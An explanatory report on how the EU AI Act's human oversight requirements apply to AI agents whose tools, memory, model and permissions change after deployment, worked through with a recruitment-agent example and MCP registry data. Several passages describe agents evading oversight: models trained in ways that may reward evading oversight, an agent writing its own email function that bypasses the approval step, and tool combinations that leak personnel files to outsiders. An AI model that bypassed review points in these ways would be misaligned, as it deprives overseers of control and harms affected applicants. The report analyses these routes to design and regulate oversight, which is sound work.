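# Human oversight of AI agents whose workflows change after deployment

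## AI agents, high-risk uses and the registered workflow

Human oversight means that people can understand what an AI system is doing, step in while it works, and stop or reverse its actions. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Companies that build these systems must decide before release where a person will review the system's work. Those review points remain suitable if the software keeps doing the same thing. But AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, can acquire new functions after release, and the original review points may not cover them.

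An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through external tools, with a language model choosing the next step. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment. The AI Act does not define agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site for businesses, explains that the Act's general definition of an AI system is wide enough to cover agents, so the ordinary rules apply to them. It describes the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

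### How an agent runs

A run starts with a goal in ordinary language and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it needs. The language model only produces text, so it cannot operate the tools itself. When that text is a tool request, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the material the model reads next. The model then produces another request or a final answer. For example, an agent summarising the applications for a vacancy might request the list of applicants, receive forty names, request the first file, receive a scanned image, and then request a text-recognition tool. Nobody set that order in advance, and the text-recognition step would not have occurred if the file had been readable.

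*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis for companies that build agents, lists five properties that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (such as by sending an email or writing to a database), and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Autonomy ranges from agents that wait for confirmation before every action to agents that complete a long task alone. Many agents also have memory. Inria (2026), the French research institute for computing, distinguishes the short-term memory of a single conversation from long-term records of earlier operations. An agent with long-term memory may handle two identical requests differently because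 of what happened between them.

A conventional workflow program, such as one for payroll, may have hundreds of branches, but a developer wrote every one, so an auditor with the code can list the possible paths before the program runs. An agent's code determines which tools are available, what permissions they have and where the program must pause for a person, but the order of the tool calls is determined only during the run. Developers often reduce this difference by placing an agent inside a fixed sequence of steps. A pause in the surrounding program then takes effect regardless of what text the model produces, but it covers only the tool or step to which the developer attached it.

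Developers once had to write code for each new tool they connected to an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard through which AI applications find and call tools offered by outside servers. The application gets a list of tools and their descriptions from a server and passes it to the model. When the model requests a tool, the application forwards the call to the server, which returns the result. Adding a function can then require only connecting another server, and whoever runs a server can change its list of tools without changing the agent's code.

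### Which uses count as high-risk

An agent's use determines whether the AI Act's strict rules apply to it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is based on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the laws require a third party to assess the product. The second is based on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

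A provider can exempt an Annex III system that performs only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that meets one of two similar conditions, as long as the system does not profile people. The draft guidelines give many examples from recruitment. Software that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications by email or organises CVs in a searchable database can be exempt, but software that scores, ranks or shortlists candidates cannot. This holds even where recruiters may override the software, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The European Commission says explicitly that adding a human reviewer does not lower the classification. A reviewer does not change the system's purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway, so that oversight cannot also be grounds for exemption.

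A system's "intended purpose" depends on what the provider writes in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. Providers therefore have considerable influence over how their systems are classified, though the European Commission would not accept a disclaimer alone. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything, and high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, those uses count as part of its intended purpose.

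Agents also raise the question of what counts as one system. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission treats linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose together as a single high-risk system. A developer therefore cannot divide recruitment among an agent that extracts data from CVs, another that compares candidates and another that drafts messages, and rely on the argument that each does only minor work. A module that might have been exempt on its own loses the exemption if the whole configuration influences key aspects of the decision. Procedural functions stay exempt only if they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. An interview scheduler that works from a list already approved by a recruiter probably meets this test, but a CV reader whose output goes straight to the scoring agent probably does not. Agents that share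 a memory will be even harder to separate.

All of this is provisional. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission intended to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

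### From assessment to use

The AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A software company that sells a recruitment agent is a provider, the employer that buys it is a deployer, and an employer that builds an agent for its own use is both. The language model inside the agent often comes from another company. Nannini and colleagues point out that the law treats the model and the system around it separately and gives their providers different obligations. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, and the system's provider is responsible for that design.

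Before release, the provider analyses the risks, writes the technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment and credit, the provider does this check itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment body. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and releases it. After release, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversight and monitor the system in operation. The provider collects data on the system's performance for as long as it remains in use, but repeats the conformity assessment only after what the Act calls a substantial modification.

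The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It also moved machinery out of the main Annex I regime and into sectoral rules. The legislators delayed the requirements mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development. The standard on human oversight is therefore still missing, and nobody has experience of enforcing the requirements.

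Under the new dates, an agent that a provider lawfully releases before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. A recruitment agent that a private employer buys in 2026 may therefore come under the rules only because of a later change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

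### What the provider puts on record

The registered workflow is the set of steps, tools and review points that the provider recorded when the system was assessed. This working term does not appear in the AI Act, and no single document corresponds to it.

Most of the content belongs in the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to describe the system's intended purpose, its general logic and architecture, and how it interacts with outside software (including other AI systems), and to assess the oversight measures it needs. The provider keeps the documentation for the authorities. Deployers do not normally see it, but they receive the instructions for use, which must set out the system's capabilities and limits, the oversight measures, and any changes the provider planned in advance.

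Neither document has to include a list of tools as such, so the level of detail depends largely on the provider. One file may list every function the agent can call and its permissions. Another may mention only "integration with HR software", leaving a later reader almost nothing to compare the agent against. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should start with a full list of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such an inventory would supply most of a registered workflow, but it is their recommendation, not the wording of the Act. Small and medium-sized firms may also submit the technical documentation in a simplified form, an option that the Omnibus extended to somewhat larger companies. How much the simplified documentation reveals about an agent's tools will depend on how the Commission designs the form.

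Under Annex VIII, the database entry for a high-risk system identifies the provider and the system, and gives its intended purpose, its market status and a basic description of its inputs and operating logic. The entry has no field for tools, permissions, the order of steps or the people who review them, so "registered" does not mean that the workflow is in a public register. Providers must also attach the instructions for use, except for systems in law enforcement, migration and border control. If those instructions are specific, an outsider may learn something about the review points from them. This registration duty does not cover Annex I products.

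When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, they left the registration entry for high-risk systems unchanged. They shortened only the entry for exempted systems, whose providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. Providers still keep the fuller reasoning in their files, and authorities can request it.

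### A recruitment agent as first assessed

Suppose that a software company sells employers an agent for the first stage of hiring. The agent reads the applications for a vacancy, scores them against the job criteria and drafts a shortlist. A recruiter approves the shortlist before anyone contacts an applicant. The registered workflow, in a provider's file that is reasonably complete, looks like this:

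| Step | Tool and permission | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the applications | Query to the applicant database, read-only | None |
| Score each application | Write access to one score field | Recruiter sees all scores alongside the draft shortlist |
| Draft the shortlist | Write access to a draft document | Recruiter approves, edits or rejects the draft |
| Contact applicants | No tool available to the agent | Recruiter does this personally |

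The agent is high-risk under Annex III because it evaluates candidates. Scoring people from their personal data will usually count as profiling, which rules out an exemption. The recruiter's approval does not change that classification, but it matters a great deal to the applicants, because the agent can reach them only through a document that a person must first accept.

Even in the original workflow, a recruiter who reads a shortlist of ten will notice an unsuitable candidate on it more easily than a suitable one among the other two hundred. The European Commission describes a similar problem with automated background checks, where an employer may set aside candidates flagged as high risk before anyone reviews them. Showing the recruiter every score reduces the problem but does not remove it. Still, the review point is sensibly placed for what the agent can do, and an assessor who compared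 the file with the software would find that they match.

The recruitment agent that Nannini and colleagues describe as typical also schedules interviews, drafts rejection emails and screens candidates by chat. If the employer's agent can do some of these things a year after its assessment, the recruiter may still be approving every shortlist, as the documents require. But the agent might then affect candidates through actions that this approval doesn't cover.

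## What the law requires an oversight path to contain

An oversight path is the route from an agent's action to a person who can understand, stop or reverse it. The AI Act does not use this term, and no single article describes a whole path. Article 14 sets out what the design of a high-risk system must allow people to do. Annex IV and Article 13 cover what the provider must document about this, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do. Together, these provisions settle most of the path before the system goes into use.

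### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus left its wording unchanged.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Providers do this design work before release, but the oversight must be effective after it. The Act does not define "effectively". Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden University, examines the word in a book chapter from May 2026. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), Fink groups the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

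Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot leave a known bias in the scoring of applicants and count on the recruiter to catch it. *Better together*, a legal article on fairness in the Act, reports that researchers also hope reviewers will correct errors and bias, give the public someone to hold accountable, and bring empathy and a sense of individual circumstances. The article concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into effect.

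Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the "risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. An agent that sends rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that only drafts them. In discussing behavioural drift, a lasting shift in what an agent does, Nannini and colleagues say that Article 14(4) requires oversight to match the system's autonomy and "adaptiveness". That word does not appear in Article 14. It comes from the Act's definition of an AI system, which lists it as something a system may show after deployment. Article 14 does not expressly require providers to plan more oversight for a system that is more likely to change. They may have to do so anyway, since a new tool can raise both an agent's risks and its autonomy, but that conclusion depends on interpretation.

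The same paragraph allows two types of measure, which a provider can combine. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a program that withholds a shortlist until a recruiter approves it. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that recruiters read a sample of the applications with low scores. In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before releasing the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out a mismatch, because over-reliance on a system's output (automation bias) arises among the deployer's staff, but Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling them to stay aware of it.

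Recital 73 in the Act's preamble calls for built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*). A pause in the surrounding program that holds an agent's email until a person releases it fits this description, but a prompt instruction to ask before sending does not, because the model may fail to follow it. Nannini and colleagues give two reasons to expect such failures from language models. The models' training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and later training by trial and reward may have rewarded evasion.

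Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it:

- They must understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter might need to know that the agent reads scanned CVs less reliably than text files.
- They must remain aware of automation bias.
- They must interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 70 indicates a strong candidate or an average one.
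- They must be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can put a low-scoring applicant back on the list, or read the applications without the agent.
- They must be able to intervene or to stop the system, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state".

A safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a machine that only has to stop moving. Suppose an agent is inviting ten candidates to interviews and someone stops it after the sixth. Four candidates have no invitation, the interviewers' calendars are half full, and messages already on the mail server will still go out. The provider has to decide in advance what the agent should finish, cancel or report when someone presses the stop button.

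The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues infer that the Act does not require a person to step in before every decision. On their reading, the provider's risk analysis determines whether an action needs approval in advance, and an action can go ahead without approval if its remaining risk is acceptable.

Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by face recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Under Recital 73, the two people may come from the same organisation, one may be the system's operator, and it can be enough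 for the system to log their separate checks automatically.

The two-person check is the only advance approval that Article 14 itself prescribes, and it applies to any action or decision based on the match. If a police agent later gained a tool for sending alerts to patrols, the check would presumably cover those alerts too, unless the exception applied. Otherwise, the provider chooses where to put the review points.

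### The documents that fix the path

The provider must assess the oversight measures and also describe them in detail in the technical documentation. Point 3 of the European Commission's *Annex IV* text requires this description, along with information on the system's capabilities, limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The documentation must also describe the deployer's interface. An authority can then check whether each foreseeable risk has a measure that addresses it, but it can't check for risks the provider did not foresee.

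The deployer works from the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page also lists among their contents any technical aids for interpreting the output, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the maintenance the system needs (including software updates) and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The instructions must be both "concise" and "complete". That is easy enough for an agent with four tools, but with forty the two aims begin to conflict, and a provider may group several functions under one general description.

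Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A junior recruiter who needs a manager's consent to reject a shortlist lacks that authority, however well trained. Deployers may organise their own staff and resources as they like to implement the oversight measures the provider indicated. Outside biometric identification, the Act does not specify how many reviewers are needed or what qualifications they must have. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart may show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has the training or authority to carry it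 out.

### The parts of a path

An oversight path has six parts. The trigger is the event that starts a review. The other parts are the reviewer, the information that the reviewer sees, the time available, the reviewer's powers and the record that remains afterwards. This division is an analytical aid, and the Act covers its parts unevenly:

| Part | Main provisions | Recruitment agent as first assessed |
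|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider chooses it under Article 14(3) | The agent completes a draft shortlist |
| Reviewer | Article 26(2) | A trained recruiter who may reject the shortlist without asking a manager |
| Information | Articles 13 and 14(4)(a) to (c) | The shortlist, every applicant's score and the applications themselves |
| Time | No specific rule | As long as the recruiter needs, since the agent cannot contact anyone |
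| Powers | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Approve, edit or reject the draft, or stop the agent |
| Record | Articles 12, 13(3)(f) and 26(6) | The agent's draft, the recruiter's final version, the name and the date |

The requirement to give reviewers enough time has the weakest legal basis. A deployer could argue that it meets Article 26(2) by assigning a competent recruiter who has four minutes for each shortlist, though a regulator might answer that "necessary support" includes time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) recommends that organisations give reviewers appropriate and sufficient time, but this advice is not binding.

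Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These logs might lack some of the information listed in the table's last row, because Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to store both the agent's draft and the reviewer's version.

### Before, during or after the action

The trigger also determines when the person gets involved. With approval before an action, the agent waits until someone agrees. With live monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can stop it. With review afterwards, a person examines what the agent has done and corrects what they still can.

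Approval in advance suits irreversible actions best. An employer can apologise for a mistaken rejection email, but the applicant has read it and may have accepted another job. Live monitoring protects the applicant only if the person monitoring can react before the action is complete, and an agent can send an email in less than a second. Developers can sometimes create enough time, for example by having the program hold outgoing messages for an hour so that a recruiter watching the queue can cancel them.

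Nannini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to payments, changes to live databases and software releases. They consider later review insufficient on its own when an irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases they call for confirmation before high-impact actions, ways to undo actions where technically possible, and automation limits that the deployer can adjust.

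The EDPS also regards oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still review the system's behaviour and intervene. It contrasts this "real-time" oversight with checks before deployment, so the term covers more than live monitoring and can include approval of individual outputs. Later review is still useful for finding patterns across outputs. If an agent scores applicants with career breaks slightly lower than others, each shortlist may look fine on its own, but three months of shortlists might reveal the difference.

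Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published some of the most detailed official advice on these choices. Its guideline (AESIA, 2025) came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a pilot programme in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements. The guideline isn't legally binding. AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025 and planned to update it after the Omnibus.

AESIA's starting principle is that a human remains in command, with final responsibility for critical decisions. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who validates each action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. (Elsewhere, "on the loop" often means live supervision.) For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends validating each action, even when there are many, and advises against relying on later review because the harm may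 be hard to reverse. Under either arrangement, the system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation.

The guideline also goes beyond the wording of Article 14. It tells companies to record the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. It suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether reviewers notice them. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real error. The guideline also says companies should pay special attention to oversight when a new release changes the data or the model, such as when a new function alters the timing of insulin doses.

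AESIA's two running examples are an insulin pump that proposes a dose and a public system that proposes an amount of aid to a family. Both produce one proposal at a time for a doctor or official to accept or change. But an agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything that looks like a proposal, and some of those steps may already have effects outside the system. AESIA acknowledges that a person often cannot intervene in every action when there are many, but it does not explain how a deployer should choose which ones to intervene in.

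The guideline also lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, while the provider supplies the technical mechanisms. This fits Article 14(3) only if the provider has assessed each setting it offers. Otherwise, an employer could switch the recruitment agent from prior approval to later review even though the provider had never examined whether later review was enough.

### The draft European standard

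A technical standard may eventually answer some of these questions. Companies do not have to follow such standards, but once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The standards bodies have split the planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight into three parts, and human oversight is now Part 3, prEN 18229-3. AESIA and Nannini and colleagues refer to the earlier plan, in which prEN 18229-1 covered all three subjects. The May 2026 draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) limits prEN 18229-1 to logging, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists transparency as Part 2. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published its edition of the Part 3 draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October,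 according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page.

The table of contents that DIN has published is more specific than Article 14. It lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, on tests for automation bias and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, each with its own requirements. Its three categories of measure are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval before an action is not a separate category, although the clauses on biometric identification provide for technical barriers against unreviewed matches. One clause covers the review of oversight assignments, but no heading mentions new tools or permissions.

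### Approval and the "liability sponge"

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contractual penalties and AI oversight, argues that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, and that neither their presence nor a recorded approval is enough. Many organisations treat such an approval as proof of oversight. The paper adds that until late 2027, only contracts between companies can settle whether a person can really override the system, if anything can.

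Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, illustrates the difference between oversight and approval with a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can usually show that the override happened, but it may be unable to show what was on the doctor's screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation, or whether there was still time to intervene. In a reply, Royce Priem observes that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so the system must record them then. The exchange took place on a discussion forum run by the European Commission and does not represent the Commission's position. Phiri also promotes a record-keeping framework of this kind. The Act supports the distinction between oversight and approval, since Article 14(4) is about what people are able to do. It gives less support to the argument for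 record-keeping, because it nowhere requires a full record of what the reviewer saw.

Fink also objects, as Nannini and colleagues report, that the overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge" who is blamed for failures that no one in that position could realistically prevent. Heavier reliance on oversight may also go with weaker safeguards elsewhere. A company that can point to a recruiter's signature has less reason to spend money on a better scoring model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same risk to the overseer, using the example of a reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day, and borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose main function is to take the blame when the system fails.

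Articles 14 and 26 of the Act place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual reviewer. Article 14(2) requires oversight in addition to the other safeguards, which remain compulsory. If the reviewer lacked the information or the power to prevent a failure, that is evidence that the provider or the deployer did not do what the law requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise treats the three hundred approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. It adds that under EU data protection law, the organisation remains accountable whatever the reviewer approves.

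*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out conditions for effective oversight, including the power to influence what happens, access to the relevant knowledge and control over one's own conduct. It finds all three reflected in Articles 14(4) and 26(2). A recruiter has to meet these conditions to be an effective overseer, and one who does can fairly be held responsible for a careless approval.

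This reply is stronger in law than in the workplace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews it. An employer can also blame a recruiter without going to court. In an opinion piece, *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop should be, and that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. Article 26(2) requires reviewers to have authority and support, but it does not expressly protect a reviewer who slows the work down by using that authority.

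### Fixed review points and continuing duties

Some parts of an oversight path depend on the provider knowing in advance what the agent can do. The clearest case is the trigger, because a developer can attach an approval step to a shortlist or an email tool only if that function exists or is planned when the program is written. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions the reviewer's screen will display. The reviewer's training reflects the capabilities described in the instructions for use. Even the choice of reviewer may depend on those capabilities, since a recruiter is well placed to judge a shortlist but perhaps not a change to the payroll database.

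The power to stop the agent depends much less on such a list. If the stop button halts the program that carries out every tool call, it also halts calls to tools that nobody anticipated during the assessment. The same applies to the decision not to use the system, which Article 14(4)(d) allows "in any particular situation". But a person needs a reason to use these powers, and that reason normally comes from a trigger or something on the screen.

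Several duties in the Act continue for as long as the system is in use. People must be able to oversee the system effectively and notice unexpected performance. Both companies monitor the system after release, and the provider must describe in the technical documentation the relevant changes it makes over the system's lifetime. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

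However, Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so an employer that follows outdated instructions may watch for the wrong things. Article 14 also sets no interval for checking that the review points still fit. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies this as an open question, along with whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a new assessment of the oversight process. If the recruitment agent gains an email tool, its stop button may be able to halt the first unapproved message, but the recruiter who approves the shortlists may not know that the agent is sending one.

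## How an agent's capabilities change after deployment

An employer chooses whether to connect an email tool to its agent, but other changes can happen without the employer choosing them. A supplier can update the server behind a tool, and an agent with long-term memory can save a note that affects its later scores. To know which review points still work, an employer needs to know what changed and who changed it.

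### What can change, and who can change it

Researchers usually sort changes by the component they affect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses four components: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also covers changes in how agents work together. A discussion of oversight should treat permissions separately, because an administrator can widen them without changing anything else.

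| Component | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer language model replaces the one the provider tested | The provider or the company that supplies the model; in some designs, the agent |
| Memory | Notes from earlier tasks build up and enter later prompts | Usually the agent; the deployer may add or delete notes |
| Tools | The agent gains a function, or an existing function starts to work differently | The provider, the deployer, an outside tool supplier or the agent |
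| Workflow | Steps run in a new order, or a check disappears | The provider or the deployer; in some designs, the agent |
| Permissions | A read-only account gains write access | Usually the deployer |

Even if an agent's tools and instructions stay the same, a new model may choose different tools or succeed at steps where the old model failed. After an update, for example, an agent that used to call a text-recognition tool for scanned CVs may read the images itself, so the tool call disappears from the logs. Some experimental agents also retrain their own models. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that this kind of training can't be precisely reversed, whereas a change to stored text is reversible.

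Memory changes an agent's prompt. The program around the model saves notes from earlier tasks, finds those that resemble the new task and adds them to the text the model reads. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this as y = π([x; M(x)]), where x is the task, M(x) is the notes retrieved for it, π is the model and y is the output. The output can change whenever M(x) does, even though the model stays fixed. An auditor who compares the code and the model with the assessed versions would find no difference.

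An agent's tools change when someone connects a new one, a supplier alters an existing one, or an agent that can run code writes its own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a function to send emails directly. If the developer attached the approval step to the official email tool, the agent's function bypasses that step. The paper calls this an emerging concern because most agents in companies cannot run code without restrictions. Where agents build up a library of their own tools, Lin and colleagues expect a useful but dangerous tool to stay in it indefinitely.

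Lin and colleagues also separate what an agent knows (its prompts and memory) from what it can do (its tools). That distinction helps an engineer decide where to look, but it matters less to the person overseeing the agent, because a saved note on how to get around a failed step can lead the agent to take a new action with the same tools.

A workflow may be a set of written instructions that the model reads or a program that controls the order of steps. Changes to the program are more serious for oversight because only the program can enforce a pause. If somebody rewrites it and leaves out the step that waits for a recruiter, nothing enforces that pause, even if the model's instructions still include it.

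Changes to an agent's permissions are easy to miss because its tools keep the same names and descriptions. Suppose an agent has a tool for editing applicant records, but the database rejects its edits because the agent's account is read-only. If an administrator later gives write access to every account in the agent's group for an unrelated reason, the same edits will succeed.

### New combinations of old tools

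An agent can also start doing something new when none of its components has changed. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless and permitted, but together they can leak confidential data. Ordinary access control does not catch this because it usually checks whether the agent may use a tool and ignores what the agent did earlier in the run. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the mechanism follows from the way agents use the result of one step in the next.

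A combination of tools may let an agent communicate with outsiders even if none of the tools looks like a communication tool. For example, an agent might be able to read personnel files and book meetings. If the booking tool has a notes field, and the calendar program emails those notes to everyone invited, the agent can send part of a personnel file to an outsider even though it has no email tool. It may run for months before a task leads it to do so.

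The agent has had this capability since it first had both tools, but the behaviour is new, and probably nobody knew about the capability before. A provider could in principle look for such combinations before release, but their number grows quickly. Four tools can be paired in 12 ways, counting order, and forty tools in 1,560. Adding a forty-first tool creates another 80 pairs, and a provider that tests only the new tool examines none of them. Most pairs will be harmless or pointless, but runs are also much longer than two steps, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen some with thousands.

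### Three changes to the recruitment agent

The recruitment agent described earlier reads applications, scores them and drafts a shortlist for a recruiter to approve. In this example, three things change in the year after its assessment.

The employer's HR department wants the agent to acknowledge applications, so it connects the agent to the company's email system through an MCP server. The email tool accepts any address, subject and text, so the agent can now also reject applicants, ask them for more documents or invite them to interviews, even before a recruiter has seen the shortlist. The entry for contacting applicants in the registered workflow still reads "No tool available to the agent".

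A change to an outside search server can alter what an agent's tool does. Suppose the agent searches the applicant database through a server run by another company. When the provider assessed the agent, the search returned every application for a vacancy. The server's operator later makes the search faster by returning only the fifty applications that best match the wording of the job advertisement. The tool's name, inputs and read-only permission stay the same. If 210 people apply, the agent never scores 160 of them. The recruiter sees every score the agent produced, but nothing in the list shows that most applicants are missing.

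The agent's memory can change how it scores applicants. In this example, the agent saves each approved shortlist, including the recruiter's edits, and retrieves the three most similar ones when it scores applicants for a new vacancy. The provider's file describes this function, but the memory was empty during the assessment. A year later, it holds sixty shortlists. If few of the people on them had career breaks, the agent may begin to score applicants with career breaks lower, even though nobody has told it to.

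*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes one possible safeguard, a second AI agent that checks each retrieved note for bias and attaches a warning. Its example is a note containing the claim that mental flexibility declines steadily with age. A checker can recognise a statement like that, but it would have more trouble with sixty shortlists that each look reasonable and contain no statement about career breaks.

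The three changes also differ in how easily the employer can date them. The employer knows when the agent gained the email tool because the employer connected the server. The supplier knows when it changed the search, but the employer may not. The shift in scoring has no single date because it came from many unremarkable approvals. Whether any of these changes requires a new assessment is a separate legal question.

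### How often outside tools change

The best data on outside tools come from the public MCP registry, a catalogue in which anyone can list a server. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole registry as of August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. 8,900 of the servers had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things the registry records: a short description, the software packages to install and the internet addresses where the server runs.

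Among the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of these. Kraishan calls a change silent when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved to a different host. The protocol does not notify applications already using such a server that their requests now go to another machine. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine and does not allege that they are malicious, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

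The silent changes are less dramatic than the 40.6% figure suggests. Kraishan counts every reworded description as a silent change, so correcting a spelling mistake counts as much as announcing a new purpose. Descriptions changed at 36.4% of the servers, accounting for most of the 40.6%, and the registry limits them to 100 characters. The percentages also exclude the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers changed what they advertised and 1.7% moved to another host.

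However, the census could not detect the changes that matter most here. The registry does not store tool definitions, which are the names, descriptions and inputs that a server sends to the model, and none of the 72,606 records contains one. A supplier could add a payment function or limit a search to fifty results without altering its registry entry, and Kraishan's comparison would miss the change. The 51.1% therefore measures how often suppliers edit their listings. The share of servers whose tools behave differently could be higher or lower.

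Kraishan also reports that, among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concludes that a typical review at installation was out of date the same day. That conclusion is too strong if, as seems likely, the time was measured from when a server was first published. Developers often correct a new release within hours, but those corrections don't affect an employer that installs the server six months later.

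*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports less change in the same registry than Kraishan found. The study reconstructed 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Three quarters of the servers observed often enough to judge never changed their entry, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's main percentages cover only servers with several versions and a period of up to eleven months.

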